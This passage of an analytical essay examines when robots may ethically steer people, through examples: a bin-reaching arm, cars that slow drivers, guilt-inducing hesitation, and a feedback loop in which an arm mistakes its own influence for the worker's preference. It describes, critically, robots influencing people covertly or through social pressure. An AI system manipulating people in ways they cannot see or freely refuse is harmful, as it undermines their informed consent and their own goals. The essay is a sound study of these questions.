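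By this standard, the arm that reaches for a bottle first does fairly well. The person can see what it is doing and still gets the kind of object they want, and if they refuse to switch, the arm usually backs off. The car that slows drivers down does badly because it works against their goal of making progress, its influence depends on them not understanding it, and drivers who refuse to slow down risk a crash.

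The standard is harder to apply when other people are affected. A car that slows a speeding driver works against that driver's immediate goal but may protect a pedestrian. Human drivers also nudge into gaps without asking permission. It is probably more reasonable to require that a robot in traffic act openly and let people safely refuse to go along with it than to require that it benefit everyone it influences.

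Being open may not be enough either. Berzuk points out in *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025) that robots increasingly imitate human social behaviour, such as hesitating before an action to give people time to react. This can trigger people's social instincts even though the robot has no inner life like a person's, which makes informed consent difficult. At the bench, a hesitation that warns the worker is useful, but one that only makes the worker feel guilty about keeping the arm waiting would be harder to justify. The worker may also not be free to refuse if the employer expects them to keep up with the arm.

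Steering can also help people. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023) trained a network to predict how people learn, and a robot used those predictions to help people form more accurate expectations. But if a person has a bias that the model leaves out, such as looking only a short way ahead, the network compensates by learning something false about them. The robot may then influence them in ways nobody intended.

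A robot that steers a person while learning from them can also mistake its own effect for the person's preference. *Responsible Personalisation* describes a loop in which the robot changes what people do and then learns from the changed behaviour. Suppose the left bin is worth −1 to the worker and the right bin −2, but having to reach past the arm lowers the left bin's value by 2 whenever the arm is working there. The left bin is then worth −3, so with β = 1 the worker goes right 73% of the time. An arm that ignores its own effect infers that the worker prefers the right bin by 1, when the worker actually prefers the left bin by 1. This mistaken inference gives the arm even more reason to stay on the left.

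The arm can break this loop by occasionally moving away from the left bin and observing which bin the worker chooses. Unlike Pandya and Liu's seeking robot, it would learn how it affects the worker by giving them more room.
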